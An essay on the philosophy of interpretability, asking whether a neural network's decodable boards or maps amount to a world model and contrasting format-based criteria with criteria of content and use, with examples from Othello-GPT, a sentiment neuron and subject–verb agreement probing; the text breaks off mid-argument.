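# Content and format as criteria for saying that a neural network has a world model

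## Content, format and use: what a claim about a world model says

Interpretability research studies how neural networks work internally. Some of its best-known results concern networks that have received only sequences of symbols. Researchers could reconstruct the board after each move of the board game Othello from numbers inside Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves. Others could place cities on a map using numbers inside Llama-2, a language model from Meta. Many people describe such a finding by saying that the network has a *world model*, an internal representation of its environment.

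Researchers disagree about what else a representation needs to count as a world model. Some look at how the information is laid out inside the network, and want to see something arranged like a board or a map. Others look at what the internal states are about and what the network does with them, and care little about the arrangement. Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, an overview of recent papers on the concept of representation in neuroscience and AI, also reports a marked lack of agreement about what the word "representation" means. These disagreements leave open what a researcher can claim after reading a board or a map out of a network.

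### Reading activations and changing them

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. For each input to the network, every layer therefore produces a long list of numbers, a vector called the layer's *activation*. The weights stay the same once training ends, but the activations change with every input. Researchers look for representations of boards and maps in the activations.

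A language model learns by next-token prediction. It receives text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the weights to make the token that actually follows more probable, without using any labels for the towns or the board squares. Finding out what the trained network does requires examining its internals. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call it a fallacy to infer from the training objective that the network can only predict tokens, because the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does.

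The usual instrument is a *probe*, a simple model trained to predict one chosen property from a network's activations. For example, to test whether the activations of a network that processes English sentences carry the grammatical number of the subject, researchers collect activations for many sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural. They fit the probe on some of these and test it on the rest. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, *w · h + b*, where *h* is the activation vector and fitting sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. If a linear probe predicts number accurately on the test sentences, the property is linearly decodable.

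The probe has to be simple because a list of Othello moves determines the board, so a sufficiently elaborate probe could compute the board from the moves alone. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) make the general point in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that when the reading function is extremely complex, it is unclear what anyone has learned about the network.

Even a simple probe shows only that the information is present. Li and colleagues describe a layer with two parts, one of which contains a good world model while the later layers use only the other. A probe would succeed on such a layer, but its success would not show how the network arrives at its output. This is a practical concern because, in a vector with thousands of entries, some weighted sum may well match a simple fact about the world by luck.

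Researchers therefore add an *intervention*, in which they change the activations and see how the output changes. In a 2017 experiment that Li and colleagues use as their running example, a network had learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and one of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative continuations when the experimenters held that neuron at zero and positive ones when they held it at one. This result is much better evidence that the neuron matters to what the network writes than a probe's accuracy would be.

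### Four towns in three formats

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, content and format, which interpretability researchers often conflate. The *vehicle* is the physical or computational state that carries the content, such as an activation or a direction in activation space. The *content* is what the representation is about, and so what would make it correct or incorrect. The *format* is how the content is laid out in the vehicle. *The Formats of Cognitive Representation* (Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, 2023) points out that coloured paper, binary code and a pattern of brain activity can all represent the same politician's face.

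*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers in the field use "feature" in two senses. Sometimes it means a component of the network, such as a neuron, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. "The network contains a map" is open to a similar confusion. It can mean that some activations are about geography, which is a claim about content, or that the activations are themselves arranged as a map is, which is a claim about format. The first could be true without the second.

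A small case makes the difference concrete. Four towns lie on a plain, and a system can store their layout, in kilometres, in any of these ways:

- as coordinates: A(0, 0), B(3, 0), C(0, 4), D(3, 4);
- as a table of six straight-line distances: AB 3, AC 4, AD 5, BC 5, BD 4, CD 3;
- as sentences: "B is 3 kilometres from A", "C is 4 kilometres from A", and so on through the six pairs.

All three carry the same distances. (The coordinates carry slightly more information, since the table also fits the mirror image of this layout.) They differ in what a system can read off directly. The coordinates give how far east D lies, but the system has to calculate the distance from A to D as √(3² + 4²) = 5. The table gives the 5 directly and leaves positions to be worked out. Sentences do the same, but they can also be vague or incomplete in ways the other two formats don't allow, as in "D is at least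 4 kilometres from A".

The formats also differ in the errors they allow. Suppose someone changes the A–D entry in the table from 5 to 8. No four towns could have these distances, because the route from A to D through B is only 3 + 4 = 7, and a straight line cannot be longer than a detour. Changing the entry to 6 is a less obvious error. Every set of three towns then passes the detour test, but no layout fits, because the other five distances allow D to be only 5 or 1.4 kilometres from A. The table has six entries, but the shape of four points on a plane has only five degrees of freedom, so the entries must obey a rule that the table does not enforce.

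The kind of error a system makes is evidence about its format. Coordinates cannot produce inconsistent distances. If the system misplaces D at (6, 4), the distances from A, B and C become about 7.2, 5 and 6. All three are false, but a country with those distances could exist. Sentences restrict errors the least, since a system can hold both "D is 5 kilometres from A" and "D is 8 kilometres from A".

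How easily a representation updates can also be evidence of its format. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani discuss an argument that the philosopher Elisabeth Camp made in 2009 about female baboons, which keep track of a ranking of families and a second ranking within each family. Camp hypothesized that the baboons represent both rankings in something like a tree diagram. Moving one individual in a tree changes its relations to everyone else at the same time. A baboon that stored the rankings as sentences would have to revise many of them (X now outranks Y, X now outranks Z), which seems like a lot of work for an animal that must adapt promptly when the hierarchy shifts.

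Klein (2025), in *What Do Language Models Model?*, draws on computer science to explain what distinguishes one format from another. Programmers define a data type by the operations it allows and by what those operations leave unchanged. For example, it makes sense to sort a list because a list has an order, which a set lacks. By the same standard, a photograph of a network diagram may carry all the information in the diagram without being one, because nobody can add a link to a photograph and have the nodes update. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani reach a similar account for brains and neural networks, on which a format consists in the constraints on how a system can transform its vehicles. If they are right, a plot of activations that looks like a map is only weak evidence that the network uses a map-like format, because the format depends on the network's own operations and not on how a researcher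 plots its activations.

Linear decodability is a partial test. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, treat it as the standard sign that information is in a *usable* format, one that later stages of processing could pick up easily. In their example, signals in the retina contain enough information to identify the object in view, but the information is so tangled that the brain must process it much further before the object could be identified from a weighted sum of signals.

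However, a network can have usable coordinates without storing them. Suppose its activation for each town holds three numbers, the squares of the town's distances from A, B and C. For D these are 25, 16 and 9. A linear probe can recover D's eastward position from the first two: (25 − 16 + 9) / 6 = 3. The same formula works for the other three towns, and a similar one gives the northward position. The probe would recover the coordinates perfectly, but the activation stores squared distances, so an experimenter could overwrite the 25 with 64 and produce a combination that no point on the plain has. To tell stored coordinates from stored distances, one has to look at which states the network can get into and what it then does.

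A network may also have no single format. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that one language model can contain several, some in directions in its vector space and others in the distances between activations.

### Content and use

*Use* is the part a representation plays in the system's later processing and behaviour. Baker and colleagues distinguish it from carrying information, carrying information relevant to the system's goals, and carrying that information in a usable format, all of which are easy to mistake for use. A rat's brain might hold the texture of a maze's walls in a form that any probe could read, even if the texture is useless for finding food. A state can also be both relevant and easy to read even if no later processing uses it.

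In the towns example, an intervention can test whether a program uses the coordinates it has in memory. Suppose an experimenter changes D's coordinates to (6, 4) and asks for the distance from A. A program that has the coordinates but answers from a list of memorised replies will still answer 5, which shows that it doesn't use them. A program that does use them will answer 7.2, and its answers for B–D and C–D will change to 5 and 6. If a program works from the table of distances instead, overwriting the A–D entry will change that one answer and leave the others at 4 and 3. A well-designed intervention can therefore provide evidence about format as well as use, though many experiments test only for use.

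Content is harder to identify, because inspecting the vehicle does not reveal what it represents. Millière and Buckner find that theories of content have converged on two conditions. The state must carry information about the thing it represents, and that information must guide what the system does next. Neither is enough, because a representation must also be capable of being wrong. Flies trigger a certain neural state in a frog, and occasionally a bee does too. If the state is simply about whatever causes it, then it is about flies-or-bees and can never be mistaken. The standard solution is to appeal to function and say that the state is about flies because evolution selected it for its role in catching them. For a neural network, training takes the place of evolution, and exactly what training on text selects for is debatable.

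Once a theory has supplied a standard of correctness, researchers can test for errors. Millière and Buckner describe a model that writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers can check whether the probe decodes "plural" from the activation, and whether pushing the activation towards "singular" corrects the verb. If both happen, they have some evidence that the network represented the subject's number incorrectly. An error made later, in choosing the verb, would produce different results.

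### A term for a structure and for a function

The idea of a world model is older than AI. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of outside reality in its head could try out various actions and choose the best before doing anything. Craik's proposal involves both structure and function: the phrase "small-scale model" suggests that the model resembles reality, as a model ship resembles a ship, while the benefit he describes comes from running the model.

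Five years later the American psychologist Edward Tolman argued that rats learn a "cognitive map" of a maze, not just a string of turns. When experimenters blocked a route the animals had learned, many chose a new path that pointed towards the food. Although "cognitive map" refers to a structure, all the evidence for it was behavioural. Neuroscientists later found cells that looked like parts of such a map when they discovered place cells in the hippocampus in 1971 and grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex in 2005.

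Early AI researchers built their world models by hand. SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s, answered questions about a table of toy blocks, such as whether a pyramid can support a block. Hand-built models did not scale to messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, saying that "the world is its own best model".

The term came back with machine learning, in more than one sense. In reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards, the definition is functional and doesn't specify layout. Mitchell explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* that a world model takes the current state and a chosen action and computes something from which one can predict the next state. Model-based systems use such predictions to plan. The term has since spread to commercial products, and Ars Technica's *Simulating everything, sort of* (2026) uses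 it for a category of systems that aim to simulate the physical world.

Interpretability researchers mean something that sits inside a network, whether or not it predicts the effects of actions. Li and colleagues offer the most explicit version. Let *w* be the state of the world, α(*w*) what the network receives of it, and *f*₁ the first part of the network. The network contains a world model if some simple function *g*, in effect a probe, satisfies

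*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*),

at least approximately, where φ(*w*) is a simplified description of the world. For a robot vacuum cleaner, *w* is the living room, α(*w*) the camera image and φ(*w*) the robot's position on a floor plan. Further conditions exclude trivial cases. If an equally simple function could extract φ(*w*) from the raw input, for instance, the network did not learn the model, and the authors warn that plain counts of which words occur together already contain some rough geography.

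A system can have a world model in one usage but not in the other. Li and colleagues remark that the networks called world models in reinforcement learning need not contain one by their definition. Yet that definition covers the neuron that tracks the mood of a review, which is a single number with hardly any structure and cannot simulate anything. Mitchell reports a proposal by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas to replace the yes-or-no question with a scale that ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. It runs from a lookup table through a map and an orrery (a clockwork model of the planets) to a full simulator. Someone still has to decide where on the scale world models begin, and whether to judge a system by its answers alone.

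Three positions on that question have taken shape:

- A representation is a world model only if it has the right format, so that relations among the internal states mirror relations among the things represented; this is the leading view among philosophers, according to Butlin, in *Cognitive Models Are Distinguished by Content, Not Format* (2022), who rejects it.
- A representation is a world model because of what it represents and what the system does with it, in whatever format it comes.
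- Mirroring matters, but only where the network's processing is sensitive to it and the network's success depends on it, a condition in the spirit of the warning that Williams, in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), gives against inferring content too quickly from a structural match.

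## The view that a world model must have the structure of a map

Philosophers have done most of the work on what is special about maps, usually by comparing them with sentences. The comparison comes from a dispute about human thought. In 1975 Jerry Fodor revived a medieval idea that people think in a mental language whose words combine into sentences. One of the main arguments for it, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, is that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, as one would expect if both thoughts consist of the same mental words in a different order. Maps seemed to offer another explanation of this ability. If they do, a mind or a machine could model its surroundings without sentences, and it makes sense to ask whether a neural network has maps or sentences.

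### Maps against sentences

Maps pass Fodor's test. Anyone who can read a map with Collingwood to the east of Fitzroy can read one with Fitzroy to the east of Collingwood. Blumson, in *Mental Maps*, uses this example to question whether maps are an alternative to language. Pieces of a map can recur in other maps as words recur in sentences, so the map of Sydney is part of the maps of Australia and the world. Contour lines even follow a recursive rule, since each line stands for a height one interval above or below its neighbour's. Blumson agrees that maps resemble what they represent, but thinks that they share the structure of language. If Blumson is right, having "map structure" doesn't distinguish a world model from a representation with the structure of language.

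*Why Maps are Not Propositional* (Camp 2018) accepts that one can write formal rules for when a simple map is true, but argues that maps and sentences combine their parts differently. In a sentence, joining a subject to a predicate can ascribe almost anything to almost anything. The order matters, so "Bob loves Mary" and "Mary loves Bob" mean different things, and speakers can nest sentences inside other sentences without limit. Putting a marker on a map, by contrast, always means that something is at the place the marker indicates.

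Maps are bad at expressing much that sentences express easily. A map can't show only that someone in a red shirt is carrying a gun, because it must also place that person somewhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the negation of a map is not a map, and neither is the disjunction of two maps. Mapmakers can express some of this by convention, for example by using stripes for alternatives, though Camp points out that the meaning then comes from the stripes and not the layout. Requiring every world model to be a map would exclude much of what a system might need to know, including general laws and mere possibilities. The case for this requirement rests on maps having advantages that make up for these limits.

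### What a map adds to a list of facts

Suppose someone marks a post office, a park and a grocery store on a town map. Anyone looking at the map can see that the post office is closer to the park than to the store, even though nobody wrote that down. A reader given the same locations in a list of sentences would have to infer it. People who study diagrams call it a "free ride" when a diagram shows a fact that the reader would otherwise have to infer.

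An example shows the size of the free ride, meaning the facts that a map supplies without their being learned separately. Among 100 places on a plain there are 4,950 pairs. Pick three of the places as landmarks, not all in one line, and suppose that a system learns the distances between the landmarks and the distance from each of the other 97 places to all three. It has learned 3 + 3 × 97 = 294 distances. If it uses them to put the 100 places on a map, the other 4,656 distances follow, including those between places that it has never encountered together. A system that stores the same 294 distances as separate sentences needs some geometry to derive any others. I think this is the best reason to care about maps in a network, because it connects the layout to correct answers to new questions, which people want from a world model.

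On a paper map, a reader can measure the distance between two points with a ruler, but a computer program needs an extra step to calculate it from the coordinates. Camp also worries that one user may have to work out what another reads off effortlessly, so she turns from how people read maps to how they change them.

Moving the marker for a grocery store on a map changes its spatial relations to everything else on the map at once. Nobody could draw a map on which only some of those relations had changed. When the relations are written as sentences, it is easy to correct one and forget the others, and each sentence is still well formed. Similarly, moving one of 100 places means changing two numbers if a system stores coordinates, or 99 if it stores a table of distances. If the system updates only some of the 99, usually no possible arrangement of the places fits the resulting table.

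The geometry of a paper map prevents only some inconsistencies. A printer could still show the same post office in two spots, and Camp treats the rule that a marker for an individual may appear only once as an extra constraint on how people interpret maps.

Camp uses the argument about updating against the philosopher Ian Pratt's 1993 analysis, on which a map amounts to a list of symbols, each paired with coordinates. She argues that, on this analysis, spatial relations have to be inferred from the pairs and background facts about the coordinates, whereas a real map displays them directly. Her objection would matter a great deal for neural networks, since some of the best-known "maps" in them are numbers that researchers read as coordinates. But a list with exactly one pair for each place can't be half-updated either, because changing a pair changes every distance calculated from it. Camp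 is more lenient about maps in computers and brains. She counts something in them as a map if it has the function of representing something with spatial structure, and if operations on the relations among its elements automatically produce the matching changes in what they represent. Coordinates in a program meet that standard as long as the program calculates its answers from them.

A map of many places is also more compact than a table of the distances between them. For 100 places, a map needs 200 coordinates and a table needs 4,950 distances; for 1,000 places, the numbers are 2,000 and 499,500. A network with limited room that has to learn many distances would therefore benefit from learning positions. This is a reason to expect maps in networks, more than a reason to withhold the term "world model" from other structures. Even as a prediction it has limits, because a language model with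 billions of weights has room for 4,950 numbers, and a network could also save space by storing each place's distance from three landmarks, which takes about 300 numbers and carries the same information as the coordinates.

How much a format saves also depends on what it represents. A family tree of 100 people, starting from one ancestor and counting one parent for each of the others, takes 99 links, and positions on a plane would help little. Even for space, neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether animals and people navigate with maps that preserve distances and angles or with graphs, in which paths link places. In *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs*, Peer, Brunec and colleagues review evidence that the brain has both, and suggest that the environment and the task determine which one a navigator uses. A sensible format requirement would therefore be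 that the layout's built-in constraints match those of the domain, with the flat map as one case.

### One map or many states

It also matters where in the system the structure is. In *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, Facchin complains that philosophers use "structural representation" for several different things, and separates four, two of which matter most here. The first, a *structural map*, is a single vehicle whose parts stand in the same pattern of relations as the parts of its target. In the standard account, which Facchin takes from the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski, the map's user must also be able to exploit this similarity. The user must be able to rely on the map when its target is out of reach, as when planning a trip at home, and to discover that the map is wrong, for instance by getting lost.

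In a *structural space*, by contrast, the structure belongs to the whole range of possible states, not to any single state. The possible heights of the mercury in a thermometer, for example, are ordered in the same way as the temperatures they indicate, although a single reading of 20 degrees doesn't resemble a temperature.

A board that researchers read out of one activation, using a different direction for each square, is at least a candidate for a structural map. But with cities, the network produces one activation when a text mentions Paris and another when it mentions Rome, and the map appears only when a researcher plots hundreds of these activations together. Like the possible heights of mercury in a thermometer, these activations form a structural space, and no single one of them is a map.

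The argument from free rides is weaker for a structural space. Neither city's activation contains the distance from Paris to Rome, so the network can get it only if both activations are available and a later computation compares them. Facchin nevertheless thinks that structural spaces suit some neural networks better than structural maps do, because individual map-like vehicles are hard to find in those networks.

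In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga (2023) argues that it is unclear whether any interpretation of structural representation can separate real representations from trivial ones. Philosophers have hoped that it could, and that this would defend the idea of representation against people who would do without it. Given Artiga's doubt, anyone who wants a format requirement for neural networks has to specify which states must have the structure and how to test for it.

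### A definition for neural networks

The most precise attempt in interpretability is the definition by Li and colleagues, in which a simple function reads a description of the world out of the network. The network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and that had one neuron tracking whether a review was favourable, shows how the pieces fit together:

- *W* is the world. Here it is the world in which people bought things, formed opinions of them and wrote reviews.
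- α is the process of observation, which turns the world into data *X*. Here α covers the writing and collecting of reviews, and *X* is their text.
- *f* is the network, a function from the data to an output *Y*. Here the output is a prediction of the next character.
- *Z* is the space of activations at some layer. Cutting the network at that layer divides *f* into an earlier part *f*₁, from *X* to *Z*, and a later part *f*₂, from *Z* to *Y*.
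- *M* is a simplified description of the world, and φ is the function that gives the right description for each state of the world. Here *M* is the writer's sentiment, and φ is a person labelling it.
- *g* is the readout, a function from *Z* to *M*. Here it picks out the value of one neuron and ignores the rest.

There are two ways to get from the world to the description: directly through φ, or through the data and the network, *W* → *X* → *Z* → *M*. The network contains the world model *M* if both give the same result, *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*). For the reviews, this means that the neuron's value agrees with the label a person would give. Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately, and Li and colleagues accept that a model found in this way may explain only part of what a network does, with assorted rules of thumb explaining the rest.

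Without a limit on *g*, every network contains a world model under this definition, including an untrained one with random weights. If *g* leaves every activation unchanged and φ is defined as the output of the longer route, the two routes agree by construction. Li and colleagues therefore require both *g* and φ to belong to classes of simple functions chosen in advance. The class for *g* might be single neurons, weighted sums or very small networks. "Simple" is harder to define for φ, because few people can write down the world that produced a set of reviews as a mathematical object. Li and colleagues settle for functions that a person can understand, and admit that this is vague.

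The definition concerns only the inside of the network, not how well it performs. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that correctly predicts every position in noughts and crosses by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. They think it unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game. Advocates of map structure would agree, since the table contains no information about any sequence that isn't in it.

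### Learned, emergent, causal

A network can satisfy the equation for uninteresting reasons, so Li and colleagues add a series of stronger conditions.

A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could have read *M* directly from the data. This condition excludes some geographic information, because word counts already contain it, but it also excludes other cases. For example, the state of a swinging pendulum at any moment consists of two numbers, its angle and its speed. A network might be given only the angle, at regular intervals, and learn to predict the next reading. Researchers might then find that its activations trace out a smoothly distorted copy of the pendulum's full behaviour, including the speed, which was never in the data. This does not show that the network learned a world model, because a theorem by Floris Takens shows that, under mild conditions, a window of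 2*n* + 1 successive readings already contains such a copy of a system with *n* numbers. For the pendulum, writing five successive readings side by side is enough to make the copy.

A world model is *emergent* if no simple function could read it from the output. If engineers had trained the review network to classify sentiment, finding sentiment inside it would be no surprise. They trained it to predict characters, so the finding is more interesting. (Other researchers call an ability emergent when it appears suddenly during training, which is a different idea.)

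Neither condition says anything about whether the rest of the network depends on *M*. For that, Li and colleagues pick out some aspect *A* of the output, such as how favourable a person would judge the network's continuation to be. Let *h* be the function that extracts this aspect from the output. The world model is *causal* if some function φ₂ from *M* to *A* gives the same result as running the later layers and then judging what they produce:

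φ₂(*g*(*z*)) = *h*(*f*₂(*z*)).

The aspect must also vary between inputs, or a constant function would qualify. The evidence that the sentiment neuron qualifies is the experiment in which fixing its value changed the tone of the network's text. One later paper questioned the neuron's role in prediction, but Li and colleagues consider that paper's results unclear.

A *causally complete* world model determines the entire output, so that φ₂(*g*(*z*)) = *f*₂(*z*). The sentiment neuron determines only a small part of the output, since the next letter of a review depends mostly on spelling and grammar. The authors doubt that anyone will ever find a complete world model in ChatGPT. They think it may be possible in artificial cases, such as networks trained to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2.

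A world model is *local* if it works only for some part *W*′ of the world. An example is a language model that researchers had tuned on English descriptions of actions in a small, restricted setting. Its activations tracked how each action changed the setting, but nobody had shown that they helped explain how the model handled other text. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most researchers can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

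### How much format the definition requires

Only the causal grades in this scheme depend on whether the network uses *M*. By the basic definition, a network whose later layers do not use *M* still contains a world model, as long as a simple function can find it. The basic definition therefore requires the model to be easy to read, but it is not obvious how far that constrains its format.

A representation that a linear probe can read is a map to some extent. Weighted sums preserve straight lines and proportions, so the probe must place the activation halfway between those of two towns at the point halfway between the towns. If the probe can recover the positions of many towns, then some linear projection of their activations is arranged as the towns are. This arrangement is a structural space in Facchin's sense, but the arguments for maps would justify requiring much more. The sentiment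 neuron satisfies the definition with a single number, which tracks the mood of a review as a thermometer tracks temperature. That number can order reviews from most negative to most positive, but it has no parts that could stand in any further relations.

The basic definition also doesn't test whether a network avoids inconsistent states. A probe that outputs two coordinates for each town will always produce a consistent layout, whatever is in the activations, so a decoded map may look orderly because of the probe. In the earlier example of an activation that stores squared distances from three towns, replacing the 25 with 64 leaves numbers that fit no point on the plain, but the probe still outputs an ordinary position, about 9.5 kilometres east and 8.9 north.

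A network can pass the linear test without storing a map, and it can also store a map and fail the test. For example, a program could store the coordinates of its towns in a digit code, with 3 stored as 8, 4 as 1 and so on, and decode them before every calculation. Changing one stored position would change all the distances that depend on it together, as Camp would want. But no weighted sum of the stored digits can recover the coordinates, because the code puts the digits out of order. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani judge format by the system's own operations, and by that standard the program's format is a map. It fails the linear test only because the researcher chose not to allow a decoding table with ten entries.

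### Whose idea of simple?

Once the class of simple functions is fixed, whether any of them works is a fact about the network. But the analyst chooses the class, and different choices give different verdicts on the same network. In the case of the sentiment neuron, if *g* may look at only one neuron, the fair comparison is with functions that look at only one character of the review. No single character reveals the writer's mood, so the model easily counts as learned. If the analyst allows weighted sums and treats the input as a list of word counts, the comparison is much tougher, because words like "refund" and "love" already reveal a good deal about the writer's mood.

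Weighted sums can also be too lenient. With 1,000 numbers in each activation, some weighted sum will match any values assigned to 1,000 towns, even telephone numbers, provided that no activation is itself a weighted sum of the others. The usual test on towns left out of the fitting would expose this. Li and colleagues also suggest replacing the earlier layers with a random function that produces activations of the same size, a check adapted from work by John Hewitt and Percy Liang. If no simple readout can recover *M* from the random activations, the trained layers probably helped make *M* recoverable.

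A better reason than convenience for preferring weighted sums is that the next layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives. It could therefore pick up a linearly readable property in a single step. This makes linear readability look more like a fact about how easily the network could use some information, and less like a fact about how the information is arranged.

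Defenders of simple readouts have a good reply to the complaint about scrambled maps. If any decoder were acceptable, a bare list of Othello moves would count as a model of the board, even though the decoder would have to contain the rules for placing and turning over discs and the list would supply only the moves. The more the readout has to do, the more of the modelling takes place there. A readout can undo a digit code with a table of ten entries and no knowledge of geography, but it needs knowledge of Othello to replay a game. I think this difference matters more than whether the readout is linear, and an analyst could take it into account by comparing how much the readout has to contain with how much it recovers.

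Researchers can often also find a scrambled map under the definition without changing the class of functions. The program with the digit code decodes its coordinates before it calculates with them. If a network did the same, researchers could cut it after the decoding step, where a linear probe would find ordinary coordinates. The definition unfairly excludes only networks that decode and calculate in one step, because plain coordinates never appear at any layer for a linear probe to find. A researcher could still change the coded position of one town in such a network and check whether all of its distances change together to match the new position.

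## The view that content and use are enough

A program that stores the positions of towns in a digit code can answer every question about distance correctly and update all its answers when a town moves. Philosophers who judge a model by its content and use see no reason to deny that the program has a world model just because a linear probe can't read the code. They consider what the program's states represent and how the program uses them, and the conditions they have proposed for deciding this don't mention how the information is laid out.

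### The conditions and how to test them

Millière and Buckner spell out the information and use conditions in roughly this form, for an internal state R and a feature X:

- *Information:* the presence of X must reliably cause R, so that R carries information about X.
- *Use:* R must drive outputs appropriate for dealing with X, so that altering R changes the behaviour in a way that makes sense given its supposed content.

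Both conditions concern the causes and effects of R, and any internal arrangement with the right causes and effects will do.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns such conditions into experiments. In each, a network performs a task, and some measure ranks its outputs as better or worse. A layer's activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the network uses that information to perform the task, and an activation could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

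The first criterion has an exact measure. The mutual information between a property *Z* and the activations *h* is

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*),

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activation and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe puts a lower limit on this quantity, because its expected error, in bits, can't be smaller than the remaining uncertainty. For example, if half the subjects in a set of sentences are singular and half are plural, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. A probe that always gives the right answer a probability of 95% has an error of −log₂ 0.95, or about 0.07 bits. The activations therefore carry at least 0.93 bits of the possible 1.

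Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the objection that correlations like this are easy to find, and interventions are the usual reply. Harding's test for use is an intervention called *ablate*, which must make every plausible probe for the property less certain while leaving probes for other properties almost unchanged. If the network uses the information, its output should then get worse in a way that relates to the property. The test for misrepresentation is an intervention called *correct*. When the output is bad, this intervention pushes the activation towards the property's true value, which should improve the output.

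### Subject–verb agreement, step by step

One of Harding's examples is the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us", which BERT, a language model that fills gaps in text, has to complete. The subject is singular but the noun nearest the gap is plural, so a network that copied the number of the nearest noun would write "wave". Suppose that it writes "waves", and that researchers suspect one of its layers of representing the subject's number. They can test this in four steps:

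1. *Decode the number.* They fit a probe for the subject's number. Some of the test sentences should have a misleading noun near the verb, or the probe might succeed by tracking the wrong noun.
2. *Remove it.* They erase the information about number and run the network again. "Waves" and "wave" should now be about equally likely. Not every drop in performance would count. If a network gave "is" a probability of 99% before the erasure and "was" 99% afterwards, its output would be worse, but the change would concern tense and not number.
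3. *Inspect a mistake.* They find a sentence with a singular subject for which the network writes a plural verb, and check whether the probe decodes "plural".
4. *Correct the state.* If it does, they shift the activation until the probe decodes "singular", leaving everything else as it was. If the network now writes a singular verb, Millière and Buckner count this as defeasible evidence that it had misrepresented the subject's number.

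Researchers have carried out the second step on real models. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 study by Lasri and colleagues, who erased grammatical number from a model's activations and found that this directly impaired agreement. Harding describes how such studies work: experimenters fit a linear probe, remove the directions it relies on from the activations, and repeat with new probes until no linear probe can detect the property.

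This technique can erase too little. The researchers who devised it found that a non-linear probe could still recover the property afterwards, so a network that uses number non-linearly might be unaffected. The technique can also erase too much, because the directions that encode number may also encode the grammatical links between words. Agreement would then fail because the network could no longer identify which noun was the subject. Harding recommends checking probes for other properties before and after the erasure, and comparing the damage with that from random changes of the same size.

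Correlated properties cause a further problem. A plural subject usually refers to several things, so a state that tracks grammatical number will also tend to track quantity. Sentences about "the scissors" can separate the two, since the noun is plural even when it refers to one pair. Harding accepts that if experimenters cannot change the information about one property without changing the information about the other, there may be no fact about which one the network represents.

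### Where the standard of correctness comes from

The first two steps don't require a notion of error. A state could pass both and be only a link in a chain of causes. The last two steps assume that "plural" was the wrong value for the state to have. Harding wants this assumption because people who explain networks also want to explain the networks' failures. In another of Harding's examples, a model that judges grammar rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. The suggestion makes sense only if a state of the model can be wrong about the word.

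The network's learning history can make an activation that encodes "plural" wrong, even though nothing in the activation itself does. During training, giving a high probability to a plural verb after a singular subject increased the network's prediction error, and the training procedure adjusted the weights to reduce that error. Training kept weights that made a layer track the subject's number because they improved the predictions. The activation's function is therefore to track number, much as a heart's function is to pump blood, and an activation that encodes "plural" for a singular subject has failed to perform that function.

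Mutations in evolution are random, while training moves a network's weights towards lower error. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference doesn't matter, because both processes create a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. Their account is convincing for grammatical number, since training on text directly penalises agreement errors. Whether it works for facts about the world beyond the text is a separate dispute.

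Harding sets the standard for error differently, by stipulating the task, so that a state represents a property only relative to that task. Baker and colleagues describe a standard that depends on usable format. If a state may be read only with weighted sums, even the best weighted sum will get some inputs wrong, and one could call those cases misrepresentations. This standard requires neither a learning history nor any use of the state, but it changes with which methods of reading are permitted, which is a drawback for anyone who wants error to be a fact about the network.

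In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) objects to making representation relative to a task, because a map of Toronto should explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Yetman also leaves misrepresentation out of the conditions for representation. A map that is accurate only about the highways still serves a driver who stays on them, and someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. A map's accuracy or inaccuracy therefore doesn't by itself explain whether its user succeeds. According to Millière and Buckner, Chalmers treats the capacity for error more as a test that a theory of content must pass than as something that gives a state its content.

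These are good reasons not to use error to detect representations, but they don't show that a representation can exist without a standard of correctness. The highway map is mostly wrong only by a standard that covers the rest of Toronto, and without a standard the driver would not have been lucky in any sense.

### The same facts in an unfamiliar code

The main argument for neutrality about format is that two systems that track the same facts, and act on them equally well, should not differ in whether they have a model. Let *f*₁ be the earlier part of a network and *f*₂ the later part, and let *r* be any one-to-one recoding of the activations between them. Now build a second network that applies *r* after the earlier part and undoes it before the later part. For every input *x*, its output is the same as before:

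*f*₂(*r*⁻¹(*r*(*f*₁(*x*)))) = *f*₂(*f*₁(*x*)).

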